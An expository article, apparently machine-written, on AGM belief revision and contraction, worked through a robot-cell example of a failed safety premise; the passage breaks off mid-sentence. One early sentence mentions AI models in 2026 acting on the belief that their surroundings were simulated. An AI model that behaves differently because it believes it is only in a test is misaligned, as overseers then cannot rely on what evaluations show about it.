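# How artificial agents should give up beliefs when a safety-relevant premise is refuted

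## The problem: a premise fails and something must be given up

Belief revision is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a database or a robot, should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them. The theory represents beliefs as sentences and is concerned with which of them the agent should keep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), interest in the subject came both from programmers, who needed procedures for correcting databases, and from philosophers such as Isaac Levi, who began in the 1970s to work out what a rational change of mind requires. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the framework that still dominates the field, known by their initials as AGM.

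An agent often judges an action to be harmless or permitted because of something it believes. A machine runs fast because it believes that nobody is near, and a software agent deletes files because it believes that it is working on a copy. Such a belief is a safety-relevant premise. Evidence against it can turn up while the agent is working, as happened in 2026 with AI models that were working on the premise that their surroundings were simulated. The agent then has to give up at least one belief, and logic alone does not determine which.

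### A robot cell

Take a robot arm in a work cell, a fenced area that people sometimes enter to load parts. The arm's controller holds four beliefs:

- W: the presence sensor works.
- R: the sensor reports that the cell is empty.
- If W and R, then E, where E is the claim that the cell is empty.
- If E, then M, where M is the claim that moving at full speed is safe.

The controller derives E from the first three beliefs, then derives M from E and the last belief, and the arm runs at full speed. Then a camera shows a person standing in the cell, which means E is false.

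W, R and the rule that leads from them to E together imply E, so they cannot all be true now that the camera has refuted E. Giving up any one of them makes the other two consistent with the camera. Logic alone therefore does not determine which one the controller should give up, and each choice calls for a different repair. If the controller keeps R and the rule, it must conclude that the sensor is broken and needs replacing. If it keeps W and the rule, it must conclude that the sensor never reported an empty cell, so the fault lies in how the controller read the signal. If it keeps W and R, it must conclude that the rule is wrong, because a working sensor can report an empty cell while somebody stands in it, perhaps in a corner that the beam does not reach.

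The last belief, "if E, then M", conflicts with nothing and can stay. But the controller can no longer use it to derive M, and the falsity of E doesn't show that M is false. The controller has lost its reason to think full speed is safe without gaining a reason to think it is dangerous. A controller that slows the arm only when it can derive that full speed is dangerous would keep the arm moving fast, while one that must derive M before moving fast would slow down, even if both held exactly the same beliefs. A sound method of belief revision therefore still needs a sound rule for acting when a belief is missing.

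Scientists face the same difficulty. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a scientist never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about instruments and surroundings. When a prediction fails, at least one member of the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases that show why always giving up the same kind of belief would be little help. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. They found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and the error was in Newton's mechanics.

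Gathering more evidence narrows the choice of what to give up and is well worth doing. For example, somebody could put a box in front of the sensor and see whether the report changes. But testing may still leave several candidates. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern consider an agent that sets the inputs of an electronic circuit and reads the outputs to locate faulty components. Each test can eliminate some sets of faults, but even when every reading fits a healthy circuit, the agent cannot rule out a fault that appears only under inputs it has not tried. Each test also rests on premises of its own, such as that the box was in the beam. And the controller has to believe something about the cell before the tests are over.

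The agent could also disbelieve the camera. Standard AGM theory excludes this option by assuming that the agent accepts all new information, though some later variants allow the agent to reject it. If the agent accepts the camera image, it must still choose which of W, R and the rule to give up.

### Assigning blame and tracing consequences

The camera refuted a conclusion, so the controller had to work out which premise was false. Suppose instead that a technician opens the sensor's housing and finds the cable cut. This refutes the premise W directly, and the controller must find which beliefs were based on it. E was based on W, and M on E, so both lose that support, though they may have other support. If a light curtain at the gate also indicates that nobody has come in, the controller can keep E, and therefore M.

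In the camera case the agent must assign blame, and in the cut cable case it must trace consequences. To assign blame, it needs to order its beliefs by how readily it should give up each one, which the literature calls entrenchment. To trace consequences, it needs a record of which beliefs support which. Without the ordering, even an agent with a perfect record can only list every belief that could be at fault, and can't choose among them. An agent that has the ordering but no record might drop W and go on believing M, which W supported.

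In *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, Shapiro (1998) lists the steps a computer program takes when it finds a contradiction. It identifies the assertions behind the contradiction (the "possible culprits"), chooses one, and deletes it along with everything derived from it. Programs could do most of this decades ago. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) described a system that records a justification for each belief. The system uses this record to revise its beliefs efficiently after someone retracts a hypothesis, and to pinpoint the assumptions underneath any given belief. How to choose among the culprits is, Shapiro writes, "much less clear". SNeBR, one program he discusses, showed the list to its user and let the user decide.

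Even the list depends on what the record contains. In the justification-based systems that Shapiro describes, the record holds simple claims and their negations but not the rules that connect them. If such a system ran the robot cell, it could flag W or R as possibly false, but never the rule, so its explanations would not include the blind corner.

The two tasks are also connected, because the agent must trace the consequences of giving up whichever belief it blames. Suppose the controller has also used W to infer from the night's log that nobody entered the cell after closing time. It must then give up that conclusion too if it blames W, but not if it blames R, this morning's report. Shapiro takes from the AGM literature the advice to blame the belief whose removal would require giving up the fewest others, and adds that he knew of no working truth maintenance system that followed it. For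 a safety-relevant premise, this advice would protect the sensor from blame because so many conclusions depend on it, but their number is no evidence that the sensor works.

Research on the two tasks developed separately. AGM theorists studied abstract orderings of beliefs, while the builders of truth maintenance systems studied dependency records, and Shapiro found that almost nobody in either group cited the other. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) see a closer connection in hindsight and treat the early dependency records as forerunners of later methods for giving up beliefs. They also note that AGM theory requires an agent to have preferences among its beliefs but offers limited guidance on how to obtain those preferences from users, data or experts.

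### Belief sets, belief bases and three operations

The theory represents an agent's beliefs in two ways. One is a belief set, usually written K, which contains everything the agent is committed to believing, including all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If Cn(A) is the set of all consequences of a set of sentences A, then K = Cn(K). No real agent works out all those consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi defends this idealisation by arguing that K describes the agent's commitments, which its actual thinking only partly fulfils.

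A belief base is the smaller collection of beliefs that the agent holds in their own right. In the robot cell, the base has the four members listed above, while E and M belong only to the belief set. Two agents can share a belief set but have different bases, and they may then revise their beliefs differently when one is refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these two beliefs separately. Bob's base contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

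The difference determines what happens to M when the robot gives up E. In a belief base, M is held only because the base implies it, so it disappears once nothing in the base does. With a belief set, the robot can consistently keep M after giving up E, and nothing in the definition of a belief set marks M as having lost its support. The robot's ordering may still remove M, but the designer has to make sure that it does.

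Agents can change a belief set K in three basic ways.

Expansion adds a claim p to the beliefs K and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). It works when p is consistent with K. If the controller expanded its beliefs by "not E" (written ¬E), it would believe both E and ¬E. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the controller would be committed to both the claim that full speed is safe and the claim that it is not.

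Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p from K without adding its negation. The result is a subset of K that does not contain p. If the manufacturer withdrew the sensor's test certificate, contraction would be the right response, because the controller would have reason to stop believing W but no reason to believe that the sensor is broken. Giving up p usually requires giving up other beliefs too, and the theory's axioms, called the contraction postulates, restrict how many.

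Revision, written K ∗ p, accepts p and gives up whatever conflicts with it. The Levi identity defines it through the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Revising by a claim p means first contracting by ¬p, then adding p. Here the camera image shows ¬E, so p is ¬E, and the controller must contract by E and then add ¬E. Suppose it chooses to drop W from its base. After the contraction it still has R, the rule and "if E, then M", but it has no belief about whether the cell is empty or whether the sensor works. It then adds ¬E, and ¬E, R and the rule together imply that W is false. The controller therefore concludes that the sensor is broken only at the second step, and this conclusion depends as much on what it chose to keep as on what the camera showed. Expansion, the step that adds the claim, is mechanical. All the choices in a revision are made during contraction, which is why theorists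 give contraction most of their attention.

An agent with a belief base can also take the steps in the opposite order, adding the new claim first and removing the conflict afterwards. The base is contradictory in between, but it still lists its sentences separately, so the agent can choose which to remove. An agent with a belief set cannot do this, because the only contradictory belief set is the one that contains every sentence, and the agent cannot recover its earlier beliefs from it.

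### When the world has changed

So far we have assumed that the camera exposed a mistake. If instead the cell was empty when the sensor reported and a person walked in a minute later, then W, R and the rule were all true, and the controller needs to update its beliefs without treating any of them as mistaken. Katsuno and Mendelzon drew this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Revision takes in new information about an unchanged world, while update takes in a change in the world, such as a pay rise in a staff database or the effects of a robot's own actions. They argued that the AGM postulates must be drastically modified to describe update.

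An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how learning more about a situation differs from learning that the situation has changed. An agent knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If the agent is told that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If it is instead told that somebody has since put a book on the table, it should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

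Confusing revision with update is dangerous in the robot cell. Friedman and Halpern show that update, as Katsuno and Mendelzon define it, amounts to assuming that abnormal events happen as late as possible, so the agent always explains an observation by a recent change. A controller that updates on the camera image will conclude that someone has just walked in. It will keep trusting the sensor, even if the sensor has not worked since Monday, and will return the arm to full speed the next time the sensor reports an empty cell. Revising every time is less dangerous, but the controller will then blame a working sensor whenever a person enters after a report.

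Time stamps remove much of the confusion. Friedman and Halpern point out that revision requires only that the truth of the sentences stay fixed, not that the world be static, as the usual account holds. "The cell is empty" can be true at ten o'clock and false a minute later, but adding "at ten o'clock" to the sentence fixes its truth value. If the sensor's report and the camera image both concern ten o'clock, as they do in the robot cell example as first described, they conflict and the controller must revise its beliefs.

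### Why probabilities do not remove the question

Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for changing degrees of belief, does not always spare an agent from choosing what to give up. Once the agent learns s, the rule gives each claim x the new probability p(x and s)/p(s). This formula has no value when p(s) is zero, so a controller that is certain of E cannot condition on E being false. Starting out less than certain helps only temporarily, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because any claim the agent conditions on rises to probability 1 and no later conditioning can lower it. Many systems also store outright beliefs with no number attached, and when a premise fails they must still choose which belief to delete.

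## What the axioms of contraction require

In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) asked what conditions any reasonable method of deleting beliefs should meet, and which methods meet them, rather than which belief an agent should delete. Gärdenfors had already proposed a list of conditions, called postulates, and Alchourrón and Makinson had studied methods that keep as much of the old beliefs as possible. The 1985 paper connected the two by proving that all the methods in a certain family, and no others, satisfy the postulates.

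### The six basic postulates

The postulates apply to a belief set K, and p is the claim to give up. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths.

- Closure: K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p). The result is again a belief set. If the controller gives up E by dropping W but keeps R and the rule, it must also believe "if W, then E", which follows from R and the rule.
- Inclusion: K ÷ p ⊆ K. Contraction adds nothing, so after the manufacturer withdraws the sensor's certificate the controller may not start believing that the sensor is broken.
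- Vacuity: if p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K. Giving up a claim that the agent never believed changes nothing. If the controller has no opinion on whether the gate is locked, an instruction to stop assuming that it is locked leaves every belief in place.
- Success: if p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p. The agent really does give up p, unless p is a logical truth, which every belief set contains. The controller cannot contract by E and keep all of W, R and the rule, because it would still be committed to E.
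- Extensionality: if p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q. Two logically equivalent claims must give the same result. Contracting by "if the cell is empty, full speed is safe" has the same effect as contracting by "if full speed is not safe, the cell is not empty".
- Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. If the agent gives up p and then adds p back, it regains every belief it lost. If the controller dropped W in order to give up E, adding E must restore W.

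Recovery is the most disputed of the six axioms, but critics have questioned others too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to inclusion: an agent usually stops believing p because it has learned something against p, and that information arguably belongs in the new belief set. The success axiom also doesn't allow for beliefs, other than logical truths, that an agent refuses to give up.

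The postulates also suit beliefs about the world better than beliefs about beliefs. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, treat contraction as the effect of a hedged announcement, such as a colleague telling Alice that her office door might be open. Agents in their model can have beliefs about what they and others believe, and many AGM postulates fail. Inclusion, for example, could fail for a controller that monitors its own beliefs. After giving up E, the controller will come to believe that it no longer believes E, which inclusion forbids because the controller didn't believe that before.

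### Giving up one of two beliefs

Evidence sometimes shows that an agent should stop relying on two beliefs together, but not which one to give up. Suppose a controller believes that a sensor works (W) and that a report was read correctly (R). A technician then finds a discrepancy in the logs that could mean a faulty sensor or a misread report. The controller must give up the conjunction "W and R", so it has to drop W, R or both. Two supplementary postulates connect this choice to what the controller would do if it had to give up W alone or R alone.

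Conjunctive overlap is the condition (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q) ⊆ K ÷ (p ∧ q). Any belief that survives giving up W and also survives giving up R must survive giving up W ∧ R. So if the controller would keep "if E, then M" in both of the first two cases, it must also keep it when giving up W ∧ R.

Conjunctive inclusion requires that if p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q), then K ÷ (p ∧ q) ⊆ K ÷ p. If the controller responds to the technician by dropping W, it must also lose everything it would lose by giving up W alone.

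Together with the basic six postulates, these two conditions rule out circular preferences. A controller with such preferences might give up W when choosing between W and R, R when choosing between R and the rule, and the rule when choosing between the rule and W.

### Building a contraction step by step

The 1985 paper's own method is partial meet contraction. The agent begins by listing the largest subsets of its beliefs that do not imply E. A subset is large enough if putting back any belief it leaves out would make it imply E again. Theorists call these subsets remainders and write the collection of them K ⊥ E. The same construction works on a belief base, and the robot's base has only three remainders:

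- {R, (W ∧ R) → E, E → M}, which leaves out W
- {W, (W ∧ R) → E, E → M}, which leaves out R
- {W, R, E → M}, which leaves out the rule

"If E, then M" appears in all of them because it never helps to imply E.

A selection function, written γ, then picks the best remainders. It must pick at least one and may pick several. Finally, the agent keeps only the beliefs that all the selected remainders share:

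K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

If γ picks only the remainder without W, the controller drops only W from its base. But if the controller has no reason to suspect the sensor more than its own reading of the report, and trusts the rule more than either, γ picks both the remainder without W and the one without R. Their intersection contains the rule and "if E, then M", so the controller drops both W and R. When it then adds ¬E from the camera, the rule implies that W and R are not both true. The controller concludes that it misread the report or the sensor is broken, without guessing which.

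An agent that cared only about losing as little as possible would always pick a single remainder, a policy theorists call maxichoice contraction. Olsson, in *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery*, objects that believing just one maximal theory is gratuitous when several are equally good, and adds that there are strong formal arguments against the policy. One such argument applies to closed belief sets. Let q be a claim on which the controller has no opinion, such as that it is raining outside. Since K contains E, it also contains "E or q" and "E or not q". Together these imply E, so a remainder cannot contain both, but it must contain one. A remainder leaves out "E or q" only if adding it would bring back E. In that case the remainder already implies "if q, then E", which is equivalent to "E or not q". When the camera shows that E is false, the controller combines this with whichever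 of the two it kept and concludes either that it is raining or that it is not, even though an image of the work cell is not evidence about the weather.

The opposite policy, full meet contraction, selects every remainder. Applied to the robot's belief base, it keeps "if E, then M" and any unrelated beliefs, such as S, the date of the arm's last service. Applied to the closed belief set K, it removes even S. K contains E, so it also contains "if S, then E", and some remainders contain this conditional instead of S. Only sentences that follow from ¬E belong to every remainder. After the camera image, the controller would believe only that the cell is not empty and whatever follows from that.

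A selection function therefore has more remainders to choose from with a belief set than with a base. If W, R, E and M are the only basic claims, the robot's belief set has eight remainders, one for each combination of truth values that W, R and M can take when E is false. Four of the eight contain M, although the controller no longer has any argument for it.

### What the representation theorems give a designer

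Alchourrón and colleagues proved two representation theorems, which match sets of postulates to methods. An operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction, that is, if and only if some selection function produces it. This still allows erratic selection functions, which favour one remainder in one contraction and reject it in the next for no reason. All eight postulates hold if and only if some selection function that produces the operation always picks the best remainders according to a single transitive preference. If C ⊑ B means that B is at least as good as C, then

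γ(K ⊥ p) = {B ∈ K ⊥ p : C ⊑ B for every C ∈ K ⊥ p}

This theorem guarantees that a controller satisfies all eight postulates, for every claim it might have to give up, if it ranks remainders by a transitive preference and intersects the best ones. If a controller makes the circular choices among W, R and the rule described earlier, an inspector can conclude that no transitive preference produces its behaviour, even without seeing inside it.

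But the theorem leaves open which preference to use. A controller can satisfy all eight postulates whether it always gives up the premise about the sensor or always gives up the rule. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, point out that the orderings theorists use could reflect personal preferences. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes that full meet contraction, which treats all remainders as equally good, satisfies all eight postulates while always leaving the smallest theory of any AGM contraction. A controller could therefore satisfy the postulates and still forget the service date whenever somebody enters the cell. Meeting the postulates is thus weak evidence that an agent gives up the right premise. The designer must supply the preference, usually as an entrenchment ordering.

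Pollock and Gillies go further and claim that virtually all the postulates are false. They argue that a theory of rational belief change must consider the arguments that support an agent's beliefs, not only the beliefs and the logical relations between them. They give the example of an object that looks red. Learning that red lights are shining on it gives us no reason to think it isn't red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is.

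Once the cable in the robot cell is cut, the sensor's report no longer supports E. But a belief set does not record that E rests on W and R, so the controller can contract by W and still believe E while satisfying all eight postulates. The arm would then run at full speed on a report from a disconnected sensor.

### Recovery and the broken sensor

Suppose the camera shows a blurred shape that may be a person. The controller contracts by E without adding ¬E, and its preference leads it to drop W. The sensor is stuck on "empty". A guard then looks into the cell and reports that nobody is there. The controller adds E, and by recovery it must believe W again. But the guard checked only the cell, and a stuck sensor is correct whenever the cell is empty. The next time somebody steps in, the sensor will still report an empty cell and the controller will trust it.

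W comes back because K, which contains W, also contains the weaker claim "if E, then W", even though nobody gave the controller that belief. Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, shows that partial meet contraction keeps a conditional like this for every belief it drops, because the conditional can never help to imply E. If a set of beliefs does not imply E, then in some possible situation all of them are true and E is false. "If E, then W" is also true in that situation, because its condition fails, so adding it to the set still does not yield E. A remainder leaves out only beliefs that would bring E back, so every remainder contains the conditional, and so does every intersection of remainders. Once the controller adds E, W follows. The philosopher Neil Tennant argued that the original proof of recovery was mistaken, but Olsson replies that Tennant overlooked the proof's assumption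 that the subsets in question are maximal.

Sven Ove Hansson's counterexamples have the same structure. In one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and gives up the belief that she had a child. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only source for either is the novel.

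In the other example, somebody believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. New information leads them to give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal. Because the contraction kept the belief that "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", they must conclude that he is a mass murderer. The agent never added back the exact belief it had given up, but any belief that implies it has the same effect. In the robot cell, a message that the cell is empty and locked would also restore trust in the sensor.

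None of this affects a single revision. If the camera clearly shows a person, the controller adds ¬E after the contraction, and ¬E implies "if E, then W", so it makes no difference whether the contraction kept the conditional. Fermé proves that the contractions he builds without recovery lead to the same revisions as the AGM contractions they come from. The dispute concerns agents that stop believing something without accepting its negation, and agents that change their minds more than once. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, report that Cantwell constructed similar counterexamples for repeated revision, so an agent still faces the difficulty even if it contracts only as part of a revision.

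### The case for keeping recovery

Recovery fits some ordinary cases, such as a person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, then believes it again, and seems to end up with the beliefs she started with. The main argument for recovery, though, is that it prevents needless loss. Chopra and colleagues describe an operation that deletes everything except logical truths whenever an agent gives up a belief. Of the six basic postulates, only recovery excludes this operation. Yet recovery does not guarantee small losses, since full meet contraction also satisfies it. Olsson accepts that recovery does not ensure even moderate loss, and defends it only as a condition that any contraction with small losses may have to meet.

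In *Belief contraction without recovery*, Hansson tried replacing recovery with a seemingly weaker condition, core-retainment. It allows an agent to drop a belief q only if q contributes to the fact that K implies p. More exactly, there must be a belief set K′ ⊆ K that does not contain p but would contain it after the agent added q. Hansson found that on belief sets, core-retainment is nearly equivalent to recovery. "If E, then W" never contributes to implying E, so core-retainment forbids the controller to drop it. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) cites a name for the way recovery tends to return, "the pertinacity of recovery". A critic who works with belief sets can therefore get rid of recovery only by letting the agent drop some beliefs that played no part in implying E.

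Chopra and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that the counterexamples tacitly assume that one source gave the reason for dropping the belief and another restored it. When the same source does both, they think recovery should hold. If the camera's software reports that the blurred shape was a compression error, the controller's reason for doubting W is gone and it should trust the sensor again. If a guard reports an empty cell, the camera image still counts against W, and W should stay out. This seems right about both cases, but a belief set doesn't record sources. Whichever source later supplies E, the controller adds E to the same contracted belief set and gets the same result. A designer who accepts this defence must therefore store more than the belief set.

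Whether recovery is plausible also depends on what contraction is for. Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, proves that an agent can be understood as keeping a belief x after contracting by p when it believes x and believes that x would hold if p were false. For example, the controller keeps W if it thinks the sensor would still be working even if the cell were not empty. On this reading, contraction is a supposition, and recovery is natural because an agent that stops supposing returns to its earlier beliefs. Bonanno allows that recovery is questionable if contraction is an actual change of belief in response to input. A controller could use contraction as supposition while planning, but it is actually changing its beliefs when it drops W because of a camera image.

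### How belief bases avoid recovery

The controller avoids this problem if it contracts its belief base instead of its belief set. "If E, then W" was never in the base, so it disappears with W. When the guard reports an empty cell, the controller adds E and derives M. It can then run the arm at full speed based on the guard's report, and it still has no belief about whether the sensor works.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Levi's example of an agent who believes that somebody tossed a coin and that it landed heads. To consider what would have happened if somebody had tossed the coin, the agent removes the belief in the toss and then puts it back. With a belief set, the belief that the coin landed heads returns too, as though any toss would have landed heads. With a base, removing the belief in the toss also removes the belief in heads, since heads implies a toss, and only the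 belief in the toss returns.

A base still needs protection against needless loss, which a postulate called relevance provides. An agent may drop q from a base A only if some set between A ÷ p and A does not imply p but would imply it with q added. The controller may therefore drop W, because R and the rule imply E only when W is added, but it may not drop "if E, then M". Hansson proved that an operation on a base is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies relevance, success, inclusion and uniformity. Uniformity requires that if exactly the same subsets of the base imply two claims, contracting by either claim leaves the same beliefs.

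It is harder to avoid recovery while keeping a closed belief set. Fermé contracts twice and keeps only what survives both times. In the robot cell the controller would contract K by E, separately contract K by "if E, then W", and take the intersection:

(K ÷ E) ∩ (K ÷ (E → W))

The result satisfies the first five postulates, and W no longer returns with E. But someone must choose which lost beliefs should stay lost, and the postulates provide no basis for that choice. Other theorists have proposed operations such as severe withdrawal, which keeps only beliefs more entrenched than the one the agent gives up. The July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes it as an open problem to construct a plausible contraction operation on belief sets without the recovery postulate.

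With a base, the result depends on how someone wrote the beliefs down. If an installer had entered "the sensor works and it reports an empty cell" as one sentence, the controller could not drop W and keep R. It would have two remainders instead of three, one without that sentence and one without the rule. If the installer had also entered "if the cell is empty, then the sensor works" as a separate belief, the guard's report would make the controller trust the sensor again.

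## Ordering beliefs by how firmly they are held

Under the 1985 theorems, the designer must supply a preference among remainders, but few people have such preferences. The robot's belief set has eight remainders for E alone, and each contains infinitely many sentences. An engineer is more likely to have a view about single beliefs, for instance that presence sensors fail more often than controllers misread reports. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson showed that an ordering of single beliefs is enough to determine every contraction. They called this ordering epistemic entrenchment, and an agent that follows it gives up its least entrenched beliefs first.

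### Five conditions on the ordering

The notation p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, and p < q means that q is strictly more entrenched. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) lists five conditions on the ordering.

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r. This rules out circular preferences.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. An agent can give up p and keep q, but it cannot give up q and keep p, because p would bring q back. Giving up p is therefore the smaller change. "The sensor works and the gate is locked" can never be more entrenched than "the sensor works".
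- Conjunctiveness: p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. The only way to give up "W and R" is to give up W or R, so losing the conjunction costs no more than losing one of its parts.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, then p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q. Claims that the agent does not believe are at the bottom.
- Maximality: if q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth. Every other belief has something above it, so the agent can always give it up.

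Dominance and conjunctiveness together imply that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct. Minimality ties the ordering to one belief set, so an agent that changes its beliefs also needs a new ordering.

The first three conditions also imply that an agent can compare any two beliefs. This is hard to arrange for an installer who has never considered whether the gate lock is more reliable than the service log. The installer cannot leave the comparison open by declaring a tie, because an agent treats tied beliefs alike and may drop both. Lindström and Rabinowicz treat revision as a relation instead of a function, so the same new claim can have several equally reasonable results. A controller built this way would still need a method for picking one.

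### The contraction rule

Once the agent has an ordering, the following rule fixes what survives when it gives up p:

q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < (p ∨ q) or p ∈ Cn(∅)

The second alternative applies only when p is a logical truth, which the agent cannot give up, so its beliefs stay the same. Otherwise, the agent keeps q if it already believed q and "p or q" is strictly more entrenched than p.

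Gärdenfors calls it somewhat counterintuitive to compare p with a disjunction to decide whether to keep q. The comparison makes more sense if we read "E or R" as the logically equivalent "if not E, then R". The controller keeps R if it holds "even if the cell is not empty, the sensor did report that it was" more firmly than it held E. It drops W if it has no comparably firm reason to think that the sensor works even if somebody is in the cell.

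Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that any ordering that meets the five conditions yields a contraction that satisfies all eight AGM postulates. Conversely, any contraction that satisfies the eight postulates comes from such an ordering, and one can work the ordering out from the agent's behaviour:

p ≤ q if and only if p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q) or p ∧ q ∈ Cn(∅)

To find out whether a controller trusts its sensor more than its reading of the reports, an inspector can make it give up "W and R" and check which beliefs it still holds. If it keeps R but not W, R is more entrenched than W.

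The rule is also trivial to apply once the ordering is available, whereas Gärdenfors describes the work of finding the relevant remainders as overwhelming. But the ordering covers infinitely many sentences, and somebody has to produce it from a short list.

### The robot cell with numbers

Give both rules strength 4, R strength 3 and W strength 2. For now only the order of these numbers matters.

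In this scheme, a derived belief is as strong as the weakest premise in its best derivation. For example, W, R and the rule "if W and R, then E" together imply E. Their conjunction has strength 2, like its weakest member, so dominance requires E to have a strength of at least 2. The controller has no other support for E, so we leave it at 2. M follows from E and a rule of strength 4, so M also has strength 2. Logical truths are stronger than everything else, and claims that the controller does not believe have strength 0.

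To contract by E, the controller compares each disjunction "E or q" with E, which has strength 2.

| Belief q | Strength of q | Strength of "E or q" | After contracting by E |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 3 | kept |
| W | 2 | 2 | dropped |
| If W and R, then E | 4 | 4 | kept |
| If E, then M | 4 | logical truth | kept |
| M | 2 | 2 | dropped |
| If E, then W | 2 | logical truth | kept |

The controller gives up W, E and M, and keeps R and both rules. A belief set does not record that M depended on E, but here the controller still gives up M because M inherited its low strength from the premises of E. If the controller then adds ¬E, it concludes that the sensor is broken.

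If the two strengths are swapped, so that W has 4 and R has 2, E and M still have strength 2 because the weakest premise is still at 2. "E or W" now has strength 4 and "E or R" has strength 2, so the controller keeps W and drops R. After adding ¬E, it concludes that the sensor never reported an empty cell. The four beliefs and the camera image are the same as before, so the ordering alone determines whether the controller drops W or R. If the rule "if W and R, then E" were the weakest of the four, the controller would drop that rule instead.

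With this way of filling in the ordering, a controller that gives up E also gives up any unrelated belief no stronger than E, which a designer could easily miss. Let S be the controller's belief about the date of the arm's last service, with strength 1. "E or S" follows from E, which has strength 2, and nothing stronger implies it, so it also has strength 2. Because "E or S" is not strictly stronger than E, the controller gives up the service date when somebody walks into the cell.

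The five conditions do not require this. They allow "E or S" to have strength 3 even though E has 2 and S has 1, in which case S survives. This ordering represents the judgement that the service date would be just as credible if the cell turned out to be occupied. The designer has to add that judgement, because four numbers for four beliefs do not include it.

### Spheres of possible situations

We can describe the same ordering in terms of situations instead of sentences. In the robot cell, a situation assigns true or false to each of W, R, E and M, so there are sixteen situations. Adam Grove (1988) arranged situations in nested spheres around the ones that fit everything the agent believes, with the more plausible situations nearer the centre.

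To draw the spheres for the original strengths, place each situation at the strength of the strongest base belief that is false in it. The innermost sphere then contains only the situation in which W, R, E and M are all true. The next sphere adds three situations at level 2, in which the sensor is broken but R and both rules hold:

- The cell is empty and full speed is safe.
- The cell is occupied and full speed is safe.
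- The cell is occupied and full speed is not safe.

Level 3 contains six situations in which both rules hold but the sensor did not report an empty cell. The remaining six, at level 4, each break one of the rules.

The strength of a belief is now the level of the nearest situation in which it is false. E has strength 2 because the nearest situations with somebody in the cell are at level 2. This is also why a conjunction is as strong as its weaker part, since "W and R" is false in every situation where W or R is false.

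To give up E, an agent must treat some situations in which E is false as possible. The AGM rule adds the nearest ones. In the robot cell, these are the two level 2 situations in which the sensor is broken and somebody is in the cell. Full speed is safe in one and unsafe in the other. The controller now considers three situations possible, including the original one, and believes whatever is true in all three. It still believes R and both rules, but no longer believes W, E or M. When the controller revises by ¬E, it keeps only the two added situations, and the sensor is broken in both.

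According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grove proved that revision by spheres produces exactly the same revisions as partial meet contraction with a transitive preference. Contraction by spheres is likewise equivalent to this kind of partial meet contraction. The eight remainders of the robot's belief set correspond to the eight situations in which E is false, so ordering the situations also orders the remainders.

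The spheres are probably the easiest version for an engineer to check. It is hard to say how entrenched "E or W" should be, but an engineer can reasonably ask whether a dead sensor or a misread signal is the more likely explanation for an unexpected person.

### Severe withdrawal

The three situations left after the contraction are also the source of the trouble with recovery. In the original situation the sensor works and the cell is empty, and in the two new ones the sensor is broken and somebody is in the cell. None of the three has both a broken sensor and an empty cell. So when a guard reports that the cell is empty, only the original situation remains, and the controller trusts its sensor again.

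Yet that missing situation was at level 2, as plausible as the two the controller admitted. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, argue that an agent that admits one situation as a possibility should admit every other situation that is at least as plausible. AGM contraction applies this principle only among situations in which p is false, and they find no justification for the restriction. The agent ranked the situations before it had any reason to doubt p, and giving up p is no reason to rank those with p false above equally plausible ones with p true.

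Their alternative, severe withdrawal, admits the whole of the smallest sphere that contains a situation in which p is false. In terms of entrenchment, the rule loses its disjunction:

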